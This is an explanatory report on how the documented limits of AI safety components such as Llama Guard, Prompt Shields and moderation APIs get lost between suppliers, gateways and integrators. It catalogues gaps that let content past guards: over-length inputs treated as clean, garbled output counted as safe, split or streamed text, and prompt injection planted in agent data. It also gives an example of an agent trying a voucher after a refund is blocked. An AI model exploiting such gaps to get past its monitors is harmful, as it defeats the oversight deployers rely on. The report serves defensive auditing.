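# How Stated Limitations of AI Safety Components Get Lost Across Supply Chains

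## What are AI safety components, and what do their makers say about their limits?

Companies that put AI models into products often add AI safety components, which are software meant to detect, block or report harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A product team can train its own component, download one or call one over the internet. If it uses someone else's, it depends on what others have published about when the component works. A stated limitation is the maker's published statement of where or when the component fails or performs poorly. This statement helps only if it reaches the people who set the component up, and there may be several organisations between them and the maker.

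AI safety components include classifiers, guard models, rule filters and monitors. A classifier takes a piece of content and returns a label or a score. A guard model is a language model trained to label text, images or actions as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the model reads the conversation and then predicts a single verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". A rule filter blocks whatever matches a list or pattern that a person wrote, such as a banned phrase or the digits of a payment card, and involves no learning. Child-protection teams use a similar method when they compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method finds only images that someone has already identified,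 so the teams pair it with classifiers that estimate whether a new image belongs in the same class. A monitor watches a running system and reports or escalates suspect behaviour, and may use any of these techniques.

### Who passes a component to whom

In an invented example, a rail company gives its passengers a chatbot that answers questions about tickets and can issue refunds. A small software firm built the chatbot and screens messages with a guard model that a large AI lab trained. The firm reaches the guard model through a gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. The lab is the supplier, which makes the component and states its limits. The gateway is an intermediary, as a model hub, cloud catalogue or software library would be. The software firm is the integrator, which builds the component into a product, and the rail company is the deployer, which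 puts the product to use.

Suppose the lab wrote that it had tested the guard model only in English. The rail company knows that many of its passengers write in other languages. The warning is useful only if someone knows both facts, and nobody in the chain starts out knowing both.

The firm can put a check in three places. It can screen the passenger's message before the chatbot's model receives it, or screen the reply before the passenger sees it. Because this chatbot can also spend money, the firm can check its actions too, so that a refund goes out only after the command passes. IBM offers its guard model, Granite Guardian, for all three checks, covering prompts, responses, and the function calls an AI agent uses to operate other software. Meta gives developers two prompt templates for its guard model, Llama Guard 4, one for checking the user's message and one for checking the model's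 reply.

Other components check less. Prompt Shields is Microsoft's detector for attempts to get a model to break its rules. TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, a page for users of that company's gateway, says the detector runs only on requests. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free service that scores text and images for harm. The service covers the arguments a model sends to a tool, but not the tool's name or description. If the integrator streams a reply to the user word by word, the scores arrive only when the reply is complete, after the user has read most of it.

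A guard model that reasons at length about a written policy can also be too slow to check every message before it goes through. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a report on two such models, describes how the company handles this with its own internal version. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth a closer look. In some circumstances it also runs the slow model alongside the conversation and steps in afterwards, which makes the guard model a monitor.

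### Miss rates, false alarms and thresholds

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a component fails to catch. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. An integrator can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise, because many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging. In an example from OpenAI, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged, but scores 0.38 for graphic violence and is not. Some suppliers leave the choice of threshold entirely to the integrator. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a guard model, released in August 2026, that takes a policy written as a plain yes/no question and returns a continuous score. The integrator then applies a threshold to that score.

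Suppose the rail chatbot handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the component lets 100 harmful requests through and flags the other 900, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Anyone reviewing the flags has 10,890 requests to check, of which about 8% are harmful. If the firm lowers the threshold, the miss rate might fall to 5% and the false alarm rate rise to 3%. Only 50 harmful requests would then get through, but reviewers would have 30,920 flagged requests to check.

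Most of the problem arises because harmful items are rare. On a test set where half the items are harmful, the original component, with the same two error rates, would be right in about 99% of its flags. A supplier can honestly publish that figure, but deployers with ordinary traffic will never get that share of correct flags.

A component's limitations also affect how many harmful requests get through. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 harmful requests are in languages that the supplier never tested, and the component misses half of those. It still misses 10% of the other 700, so 70 requests get through in the tested languages and 150 in the untested ones. That is 22% of all the harmful requests, which the firm has no reason to expect after reading a figure of 10%.

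A threshold is also only as reliable as the scores it is applied to. Lek and colleagues measured the average gap between guard models' confidence and their accuracy. The gap was about 14 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, a widely known guard model, and about 9 for the model they proposed. An integrator who sets a threshold of 0.9 and assumes it means a 90% chance of harm may therefore misjudge the actual probability.

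### Five kinds of stated limitation

What suppliers publish about limits falls roughly into five kinds: scope, operating conditions, measured performance, reliance on other safeguards, and change over time.

Scope concerns what the supplier built and tested the component for, mostly languages and types of harm. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English data. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation lists eight languages and warns that others might work "but with varying quality". According to OpenAI's guide, several of the service's harm categories, including sexual content involving minors, work only on text. An image sent on its own scores 0 in those categories, which an integrator could easily mistake for a clean result. Another field in the response lists which types of input each score applies to, but a developer has to know to check it.

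A guard model's list of harms can also be too short. Air Canada became legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, and *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong refund lies far outside the fixed harm categories of most guard models. Our imaginary rail company, whose chatbot also hands out refunds, could lose money this way even if its guard model performed exactly as the supplier promised.

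A scope limit marks where the supplier's evidence stops, and the component may still work beyond it. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took the top three places on a benchmark with tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish, built by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and that the models did well in languages IBM had not trained them on. An integrator who ignores an "English only" limit will therefore sometimes have no problems, but nobody can tell in advance for which languages, and four large European ones are probably the easy cases.

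Operating conditions are about how the integrator runs the component. Many are conditions of use, which are requirements the integrator must meet for the safety claim to hold. IBM says developers must use Granite Guardian only in its prescribed yes/no scoring mode, with the specified template, and warns that any deviation may produce unexpected or harmful outputs. Microsoft's 2024 preview documentation for Prompt Shields set a maximum of 10,000 characters per call, beyond which the service returns an error, and TrueFoundry gives its gateway customers the same figure. The integrator decides how to handle that error. If its code treats "no answer" as "no attack found", anyone can get past the shield by sending a message over the limit.

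A supplier can also enforce a condition, so that it holds even if nobody reads the documentation. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) announces that OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse images will be available through Coop, a free tool for reviewing flagged content. OpenAI approves only organisations that can review what the classifier flags and report it to the US clearing house for such material.

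Measured performance is the most informative kind of stated limitation and often the hardest to use. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the same classifier's main signal correctly flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A platform with those numbers can send more images to human reviewers, or at least know which groups' abuse images it is more likely to miss.

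Other published figures are harder to convert into miss rates. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each harm category a score that summarises performance across all possible thresholds, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. An integrator can see that the component is much weaker on threats, but cannot work out how many threats it will miss at the threshold the product uses. For the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, OpenAI reports 46.3% accuracy on a test that gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 43.2%. These accuracy figures are not miss rates either. OpenAI's more practical warning is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

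Some suppliers state that their component should not be used alone. Microsoft says that Prompt Shields may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts, and tells developers: "Always implement additional validation layers." This is arguably the most important limitation on the page, but it appears in the troubleshooting list, after the advice on invalid keys, and not under the earlier heading "Limitations", which covers languages, text length, regions and rate limits. Microsoft does not specify there what the additional layers should be. OpenAI asks developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, which again assumes that the integrator has built something else to make the decision.

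Lastly, a component can change after the integrator has tested it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that custom policies relying on the scores may need recalibration. After an upgrade, a threshold of 0.7 may let through a different set of messages, even if the integrator's code hasn't changed. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI describes calibrating the scores to reflect the likelihood that content belongs in a category. If each later version does the same, old thresholds should work more consistently across upgrades.

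Documentation can go out of date even when the component stays the same. The developer document for the moderation model is dated June 2026, but OpenAI ran its evaluations in September 2024 and notes that they do not cover more recent datasets or models. Limits can also loosen. Microsoft's 2024 preview page described Prompt Shields as optimised for English. The list of eight languages has since replaced that description, so an intermediary that copied the old text and never checked it again now passes on an outdated limit.

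### Where suppliers write limits down

The standard place to state a model's limits is its model card, a document published with the model that also describes its intended use and performance. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examines the lack of model cards for child-safety classifiers. It argues that cards spread among general-purpose models because suppliers were competing for developers, who wanted to know what they were choosing, while makers of child-safety classifiers felt no such pressure. Fewer than five commercial products existed for detecting previously uncatalogued abuse images. An engineer typically could not find out whether a vendor had trained its classifier on verified abuse images or had combined a nudity detector with an age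 estimator. The second method can miss images in which the child's face is not visible.

François and colleagues argue that publishing these limits is worthwhile even if it helps people evade detection, because attackers find the weaknesses anyway and a team can't cover a gap it doesn't know about. That seems right for overall miss rates, but it would be harder to defend publishing a list of the exact inputs that get through.

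In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its abuse-image classifier, covering intended uses, integration into a child safety system and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the card as the first of its kind, though they are not entirely neutral: one of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, whose tool carries the classifier. Still, the gap between racial groups is public only because OpenAI chose to report it.

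Many limits don't appear in a card. Microsoft puts its own in product documentation. OpenAI splits the limits of its moderation service between two documents. The warning about recalibration is in the online guide and the age of the tests is in the PDF for developers, so someone who reads only one document misses the limit stated in the other.

### Four ways a limit can fail to protect anyone

Back to the rail company, whose chatbot has just let through something vile in Polish. At least one of four things has gone wrong.

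1. Nobody stated the limit. This was the normal condition of abuse-image classifiers until November 2026, and it can happen inside an otherwise frank document. OpenAI's developer document gives category scores for text only, although the component also accepts images.
2. The supplier stated it, but an intermediary did not pass it on. The gateway's page for the guard model might give the price and the speed and leave out the line about English. Intermediaries can do better than this: on Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page, written for people who run models on their own computers, both the restriction to English and the restriction to yes/no scoring appear.
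3. The intermediary passed it on, but the integrator did not read it. The developer copied the code sample from the top of the page and closed the tab.
4. The integrator read it and did not act on it. The developer saw the line, meant to ask the rail company what languages its passengers write in, and shipped the product on Friday.

The passenger cannot tell these cases apart, and the rail company can do so only by investigating. The cases need largely different remedies. A better model card helps when nobody had stated the limit, but not when a developer read the old card and was in too much of a hurry to act on it. Identifying them also takes different evidence. Anyone can compare a supplier's documents with an intermediary's to see what is missing, but finding out whether a developer missed a warning or ignored it requires watching developers at work or asking them.

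## What happens to one guard model's stated limits as it is resold and built into products?

Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, is suited to tracing a limit from supplier to product because Meta wrote down the models' limits and many companies pass the models on. Developers can download the models under Meta's licence. Other companies host them, sell access to them or build them into software, and each describes its offering to customers on its own page. Two generations are in circulation. Llama Guard 3 has a version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that handles only text. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and handles both text and images.

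### The limits Meta published

Microsoft's Azure catalogue carries *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's model card for the text-only version. The model labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, adds codes for any of 14 harm categories, from violent crimes (S1) to attempts to abuse a tool that runs code (S14). Meta lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Polish is not among them, so if the rail company's chatbot relied on Llama Guard, the message that got through was outside the guard's stated scope.

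Under the heading "Limitations", Meta gives three more:

- **Training data.** Llama Guard 3 is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 with extra training, so gaps in its training data may limit its common sense, its ability in other languages and how much of the safety policy it covers.
- **Current facts.** Some categories need up-to-date knowledge, and Meta names defamation, intellectual property and elections. A guard cannot tell that a claim about a polling station is false if the station moved after its training ended. Meta recommends "more complex systems" for products that are highly sensitive to these harms, and leaves open what those systems are.
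- **Manipulation.** Attackers may be able to write inputs that get around the guard or change what it does.

Elsewhere in the card, Meta warns that adding the guard may make a product refuse more harmless prompts. It also says that guard models are hard to compare, because each does best on tests that match its own policy.

Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 keeps all three entries and adds a fourth about the number of images in a prompt. Meta tested the model mostly on prompts with a few images, usually three, so performance may differ with many more. The entry on manipulation now also refers readers to Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate model for detecting prompt attacks.

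Meta's developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, lists further limits for Llama Guard 4: text accompanying an image should be in English, the model is not meant for judging an image on its own, and it does not support images made with generative AI. The last exclusion is serious for anyone who wants to check the output of an image generator.

A developer has to check the performance tables to learn how often the guard fails. In Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 6.9% of harmful chatbot replies in English and 19.5% in the multilingual set. Meta also offers a compressed version that is cheaper to run, which missed 21.5% of harmful replies in the multilingual set.

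The figures for Llama Guard 4 are much worse. It missed 31% of harmful replies in English and 57% across the seven other languages. It missed 59% when the prompt included a single image. Meta also reports the change from Llama Guard 3, which implies that the older model missed about 35% in English and 55% in the other languages on the same test.

Meta has published two miss rates for Llama Guard 3 checking English replies, 7% and 35%. The test sets evidently differ, and the later figure, 35%, is an average that gives every harm category equal weight. Both figures may be correct, but a developer who reads only the Llama Guard 3 card sees only the 7%. The multilingual figures also cast some doubt on the word "supported", which a developer might reasonably take to mean that the guard catches most of the harmful content in those languages.

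### Which limits reached the customer's page

Companies that only host the model mostly copied Meta's whole card. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page, where developers can rent the model for $0.18 per million tokens (word fragments), includes the full Limitations section and a correctly labelled performance table. An account called project-free-llama has re-uploaded Llama Guard 4 to Hugging Face, a public hub for models. This unofficial copy, which had 209 downloads in a month, includes all the limits stated in Meta's card.

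NVIDIA states the limits in its model catalogue and in *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, a page of its developer documentation. In the saved text of both pages, however, the performance table has no row labels. The figures 69% and 43% appear one above the other, and nothing shows that 43% is the share of harmful replies caught in languages other than English. The overview page also includes a standard form on which NVIDIA gives the benchmark score as "Undisclosed", although the scores appear further down the same page.

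Azure's copy of the Llama Guard 3 card is also complete, but the summary panel beside it understates the model's language support, showing "1 Language" where the card lists eight.

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a software library that lets developers call many guard models in the same way. Its Llama Guard page lists all eight languages and links to Meta's model card.

OpenRouter is a gateway, like the one in the rail company's chain. Its page *Meta: Llama Guard 4 12B* has a two-paragraph description, a price and a short list of questions and answers. The description mentions "English and multiple supported languages" without naming the others, and the limits are missing. It also uses the phrase "robust safety classification", though the word "robust" is not in the card text the hosts copied. OpenRouter gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2024, so a careful reader could infer that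 the guard has no information about an election in 2026.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, built Llama Guard 3 into a product feature called Guardrails. Liao's announcement for Cloudflare, *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, included none of the four limits on the Llama Guard 3 card. In November 2025, the limits were also missing from *Usage considerations*, a page of Cloudflare's official documentation.

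The table covers the four limits that both generations share. "Linked only" means that the page links to a model card for the limit.

| Page | Llama Guard version | Date | Languages | Current facts | Training data | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's copy of Meta's card | 3 | 8 June 2026 | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated |
| DeepInfra | 4 | 24 May 2026 | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated |
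| NVIDIA, catalogue | 4 | 8 June 2026 | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated |
| NVIDIA, overview | 4 | 11 August 2026 | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated |
| Hugging Face, re-upload | 4 | 9 July 2026 | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated |
| any-guardrail, *Llama Guard* | 3 | 24 August 2026 | Repeated | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only |
| OpenRouter | 4 | 8 November 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
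| Cloudflare launch post, Liao | 3 | February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cloudflare, usage page | 3 | 23 November 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

OpenRouter links to the model's weights, and Cloudflare's usage page links the model's name. Neither link is presented as a place to find the model's limits, so the table lists both as absent.

All four copies of the Llama Guard 4 card keep the warning about large numbers of images. None of the intermediaries' pages include the three image restrictions from Meta's developer documentation, though the copied cards do refer readers to Meta's documentation "to get started". The restrictions seem to be missing because intermediaries copy the card, and Meta put the restrictions elsewhere.

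On these pages, the limits survived when someone pasted the whole card, but not when someone wrote a new description. That makes sense, because pasting takes no judgement about what matters, while someone writing two paragraphs has to leave out nearly everything and will tend to keep what the product does.

Five of the nine pages in the table repeat all the stated limits, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens, because all nine pages concern one family of models and two of the five belong to NVIDIA. The trace does show that limits are sometimes repeated in full and sometimes not, even for a well-documented model from a large company. Llama Guard is probably an easy case, since its card is public and simple to copy. Larger surveys are needed to measure how much documentation is passed on across models in general.

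The pages also date from different months, and companies edit them. In the table, the text common to the DeepInfra, NVIDIA and Hugging Face uploader's versions stands in for Meta's card for Llama Guard 4, so a line that all three had dropped would not show up.

DeepInfra's page repeats the limits, but only near the bottom, after the price, a chat box, definitions of all 14 harm categories and an account of how Meta cut the model down from a larger one. A developer who wants to start calling the model has little reason to scroll that far and may not notice the limits.

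### What Cloudflare's launch post left out

Guardrails is a feature of AI Gateway, a Cloudflare service that passes requests from an app to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloudflare says Guardrails launched on 26 February 2025. A customer chooses whether to check prompts, responses or both, and sets harm categories to "flag" or "block". The gateway runs each prompt through Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare's own servers. If the guard finds something in a blocked category, the gateway returns an error and the provider never receives the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the provider, and the gateway checks the reply before the user gets it.

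According to Liao, the gateway inspects "all interactions" and gives a safe experience "regardless of the model or provider you use". The post explicitly states one limit, that Guardrails works only with text-based models. A reader can infer another from Cloudflare's plan to add protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads.

The official documentation has an exception that contradicts "all interactions". According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, what the gateway checks depends on the type of model. For models that generate text, it checks both the prompt and the response. For embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, it checks only the prompt, which is sensible because the output has nothing to moderate. If the gateway cannot determine the type, it also checks only the prompt, so the response goes through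 unchecked.

Suppose the rail company's software firm connects an unusual model and sets every category to "block" for responses. If the gateway does not recognise the model's type, that setting has no effect. Cloudflare does not define "unknown" on that page, but customers can connect models they host themselves, and those seem the most likely to go unrecognised. Some of them will have had less safety training than the large commercial models, so the gateway would not be checking the responses that most need it.

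This limit comes from Cloudflare's software and would exist even if Llama Guard never made an error. Meta could not have warned anyone about it, so it does not appear in Meta's model card.

Another such limit concerns streamed responses, which users read before a guard can judge the whole text. In August 2026, preview builds of Cloudflare's documentation stated that Guardrails did not yet support streamed responses and that support was planned.

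"Not supported" could mean that a streamed request fails, or that it succeeds without protection. According to a preview build from the end of that month, Guardrails still checks the prompt and can block it, but its handling of the reply depends on which Cloudflare interface the developer uses. On the general-purpose interface, the REST API, Cloudflare evaluates the reply and logs the result, but the user still receives the full stream. A customer who chose "block" therefore gets a log entry, which somebody can investigate afterwards, instead of the filtering they asked for.

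Cloudflare also restored a limit in the same preview builds, which list all eight supported languages. The usage page lacked this list in November 2025, as did the launch post in February. Next to the list, Cloudflare says it provides Llama Guard "as-is", without guarantees, and that customers are responsible for the results of using the gateway. The list makes this disclaimer a little fairer to customers, who can at least see that Polish is missing.

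According to the preview builds, the gateway cuts a long prompt or response into pieces and sends each to the guard separately. Cloudflare presents this as a way to check everything, and it probably works for most harmful content. But the guard could miss content that is harmful only when two pieces are combined, such as a recipe with its ingredients in one piece and its method in the next. Meta's card gives no miss rate for text split this way.

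When the guard gives no answer, Cloudflare blocks the request if the customer has set at least one category to "block". This is cautious, but it means that an outage of the guard also takes down the chatbot. The page gives no rule for customers who only flag, and their requests presumably go through unchecked. Cloudflare also reserves the right to change the model behind Guardrails.

A launch post isn't expected to list every exception, and Liao directs readers to the documentation. But the people who decide to buy a safety feature may well read only the announcement, and its promise about "all interactions" covers what they want to know.

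### Limits in other software built around the guard

The any-guardrail library adds a different kind of limit. Its *Llama Guard* page states that the wrapper accepts only text and takes one prompt at a time, with or without a reply. The wrapper deliberately does not support Llama Guard 4, whose image-processing software is not among the library's declared packages.

The wrapper also returns only a verdict, without a score. Meta's card explains how to get a score by taking the probability that the guard's first word will be "unsafe", and then compare it with a threshold. An integrator who reads the card will expect to choose that threshold, but can't do so through this wrapper.

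According to the same page, the library marks a message as invalid if the guard's output contains the word "unsafe", and as valid otherwise. An empty or garbled output therefore counts as safe, whereas Cloudflare blocks the message when the guard returns nothing. Two developers could use the same guard model and get opposite results from the same malfunction, and neither could learn from Meta's model card which to expect.

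The library's page also adds useful test results on six public datasets. On four of them, the guard scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. On the other two, which contain harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, it wrongly flagged 2.8% and 12.6%. The results table doesn't show which of the two supported sizes of Llama Guard 3 produced these figures, and one is eight times the size of the other.

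Like Cloudflare's gateway, agentgateway checks less traffic than a customer might assume. It runs its guards only on types of traffic that carry a conversation with a language model, so they do not check embedding requests or traffic that the gateway merely passes along. Its option to mask sensitive text does not work on streamed replies. The documentation's warning about coverage seems about as clear as it can be, with a table showing which types of traffic the guards cover and advice to developers to check it before they route anything.

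An integrator therefore needs two sets of limits, one from the supplier and one from whoever built the software around the component. Even a perfect copy of Meta's card would provide only the supplier's limits.

### What the guard misses outside its intended setting

Losing a line about scope can do serious harm, and this has been measured in AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to send email or move money. It also reads outside material, in which an attacker can plant instructions. For example, a passenger's complaint to the rail company might include a line telling the chatbot to refund ten other bookings.

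*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studied guards that inspect an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of policy violations in a curated set but 54% in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. It wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases in the curated set and 10% in AgentDojo, so a stricter threshold does not seem to explain the difference.

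The lower figure is not surprising, because Meta built the guard to detect 14 categories of harmful content, and a planted instruction need not contain any. "Refund these ten bookings", for example, is neither hateful nor violent. Fraud is included under non-violent crimes, so the guard might catch such a line, but only if it detects that the request is fraudulent.

Even a careful reader of the Llama Guard 3 card might not have expected this. Meta warns there that prompt injection might bypass the guard itself. An instruction aimed at the agent is a different problem, because the guard can work as designed and still not flag it. The Llama Guard 4 card comes closer, since it refers readers to Prompt Guard 2, a more suitable tool. A developer who found Llama Guard 4 through DeepInfra or NVIDIA could follow that reference, but OpenRouter's page doesn't mention any such tool.

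The 85% may be generous, since people chose those examples by hand. Either figure is also hard to apply to a live product because, as Ray points out, blocking an action can change what an agent does next. If the rail chatbot cannot issue a refund, it may try to send a voucher, and a test on a fixed list of actions does not include that second attempt. The harm that gets through in use could therefore be higher or lower than in the test.

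Ray gives a mathematical reason to doubt that cleverer software around the guard would fix the problem. If the stream of proposed actions is fixed and the software receives only the guard's score, each miss rate the integrator accepts sets a minimum rate of false blocks. To reduce both kinds of error, the integrator needs more information, such as whether an instruction came from the passenger or from a document, or a guard that makes better use of the text.

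Results on ordinary harmful requests vary even more. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that an unmodified Llama Guard 3 caught an average of 30% of harmful items across 24 outside benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with any-guardrail's figures, where the lowest F1 score was 0.76. A guard must catch at least 61% of harmful items to reach that score.

Part of the explanation is probably that a guard does best on tests that match its policy, as Meta cautions, and 24 benchmarks will contain plenty of content that Llama Guard's categories treat differently. The threshold may matter too, because the guard flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts in that study and may have been set to flag very little. An integrator looking for Llama Guard 3's miss rate can now find figures of about 7%, 35% and 70%, all from serious tests, and the rate in a particular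 product may differ from all three.

The same study includes a harder test, using 105 harmful requests that a model had answered instead of refusing. A guard could help most in these cases, but the unmodified guard caught about five of them.

After further training on sets of related harmful requests, the guard caught 99% of the 105, but it also flagged 38% of harmless prompts with indirect wording, up from 0.5%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced that to about 1%, and the guard still caught 90% of the harmful requests. However, it wrongly flagged 30% of XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 1.6% before any of this training. A refined method reduced the 30% to 13%.

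An integrator might well accept those false alarms to catch so much more. But Meta's card no longer describes the resulting guard, whose miss rates and false alarm rates have both changed. Only the integrator can measure the new rates. If the rail company's software firm retrained Llama Guard and then sold its chatbot to a bus operator, the firm would be the supplier and would have to write down the new limits.

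## How much of a model's documentation survives reuse?

People often build on someone else's model, as a firm would if it retrained Llama Guard and sold the result. On Hugging Face, people have modified published models and uploaded the new versions with their own model cards hundreds of thousands of times. The new card may repeat the old one's limits, link to them or leave them out. Because the cards are public, researchers can count what happens to documentation on a much larger scale than nine pages about one guard model allow. But the counts cover models of every kind, and none of them measures whether a stated limit carries over from one card to the next.

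### Parents, children and shorter cards

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They built family trees from the tags that name the model a developer started from, treating that model as the parent and the new one as its child. A child can be a fine-tune (the parent with extra training), a quantisation (the parent with its numbers stored less precisely, to save space), an adapter (a small trained add-on) or a merge of several models. The tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 models in five generations. IBM's original had 18 children, of which 13 were quantisations, and only two of the 18 had children of their own.

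In parent-child pairs where both models had a card, the child's card was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, roughly half the length of the parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or quantisations, which suggests that training software generates those cards.

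Laufer and colleagues take this as a sign that developers put less effort into documentation with each generation. That is probably right, but the comparison is a little unfair to the children. A base model with 500 children appears in 500 pairs, and the models with that many children tend to come from large companies that can pay someone to write a long card. Much of the gap may therefore be between a company's main product and somebody's weekend project. The children's cards are also still longer than the average card on the hub, which had 3,576 characters. (Averages need some care here, since the longest card had more than 18 million characters and the median card had 2,073.)

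The trees also include only the parents that developers declared, and many developers declare nothing. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked at more than 800,000 models on the hub and found that at least 36% had no card. They used Llama 3 to read the remaining cards, and about 35% of those had no useful information about the model's origins. After checking 500 cards by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent rather than the original ancestor. Together, these figures imply that about one model in five has a card that names its actual parent.

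Horwitz and colleagues traced parentage and did not check for limitations. But a developer who doesn't know that a filter descends from Llama Guard has no reason to read Meta's card. The later study found that the share of models without a card had fallen only slightly, to 33% in 2025. Almost every model in a family tree had a card, so people who declare a parent are probably more careful, and documentation may be lost faster in families that nobody declared.

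### How much the cards said in the first place

Reuse can lose a model's limitations only if the original documentation stated them. In 2022, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues assessed 132 model documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and company websites by hand, using 22 yes/no questions (*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, 2023). Only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics at all. Fewer than 10% gave a measurement to support that discussion.

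Where documentation existed, its quality varied enormously. In one of the good examples, the model card for PeopleNet, which detects people and bags in images, NVIDIA warned that the model might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden and in dark conditions. Someone fitting cameras in a dim car park can act on that warning. In its ethics section, another company said only that its developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

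Four years later, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what the supplier forbids people to do with the model.

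The 75.2% may overstate the improvement since 2022 because it comes from a search for keywords, taken from a list of AI risks by the US standards agency NIST. The search can't distinguish a card that reports bias test results from one that says no bias testing was done. Chae and colleagues criticize the safety content the search found. Safety sections often contained general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without naming a test, an observed failure or the conditions under which safety gets worse. Integrators can't act on such disclaimers, so Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card.

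The share of models with a usage policy excludes Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues did not count that policy because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would nearly double the share, to about 40%. They were right to leave it out, because a developer reading the card would not learn of it. Meta's image restrictions for Llama Guard 4 were lost in much the same way.

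Chae and colleagues found no relationship between how heavily a model is used and how well it is documented. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more safety keywords and Qwen using fewer. Bhat and colleagues had also found no significant difference in documentation between the top 100 models on Hugging Face and the next 270.

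In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models and found that the median card had 451 words among the most-downloaded tenth, compared with 234 among the bottom four-fifths. This seems to contradict Chae and Bhat's result, but both can be true, because Chae and Bhat compared famous models with slightly less famous ones, while Wu and colleagues compared popular models with obscure ones. The extra words also may not be warnings, since the popular cards had more code examples and more links to papers. Wu and colleagues read 18 popular cards by hand and found some text on limits or intended use in 12 of them.

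A count limited to what software can extract gives a much lower figure. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool that reads a model's page and produces a bill of materials, a structured list of what the model is and what it came from. Across 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, the tool filled in the limitations field for 16.74% and the safety-risk field for 9.76%.

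The tool likely caused some of this shortfall, since it found no statement of intended use for any of the models, while Bhat and colleagues had found one in more than half of their documents. Still, a gateway that automatically showed limits next to each model would need something like these fields, and for most models it would currently have nothing to show.

| Study | What it examined | What counted | Share |
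|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents, 2022 | A reader found a description of out-of-scope uses | 32% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields, measured by keyword | 75.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards, 2026 | Readers found text on limits or intended use | 67% |
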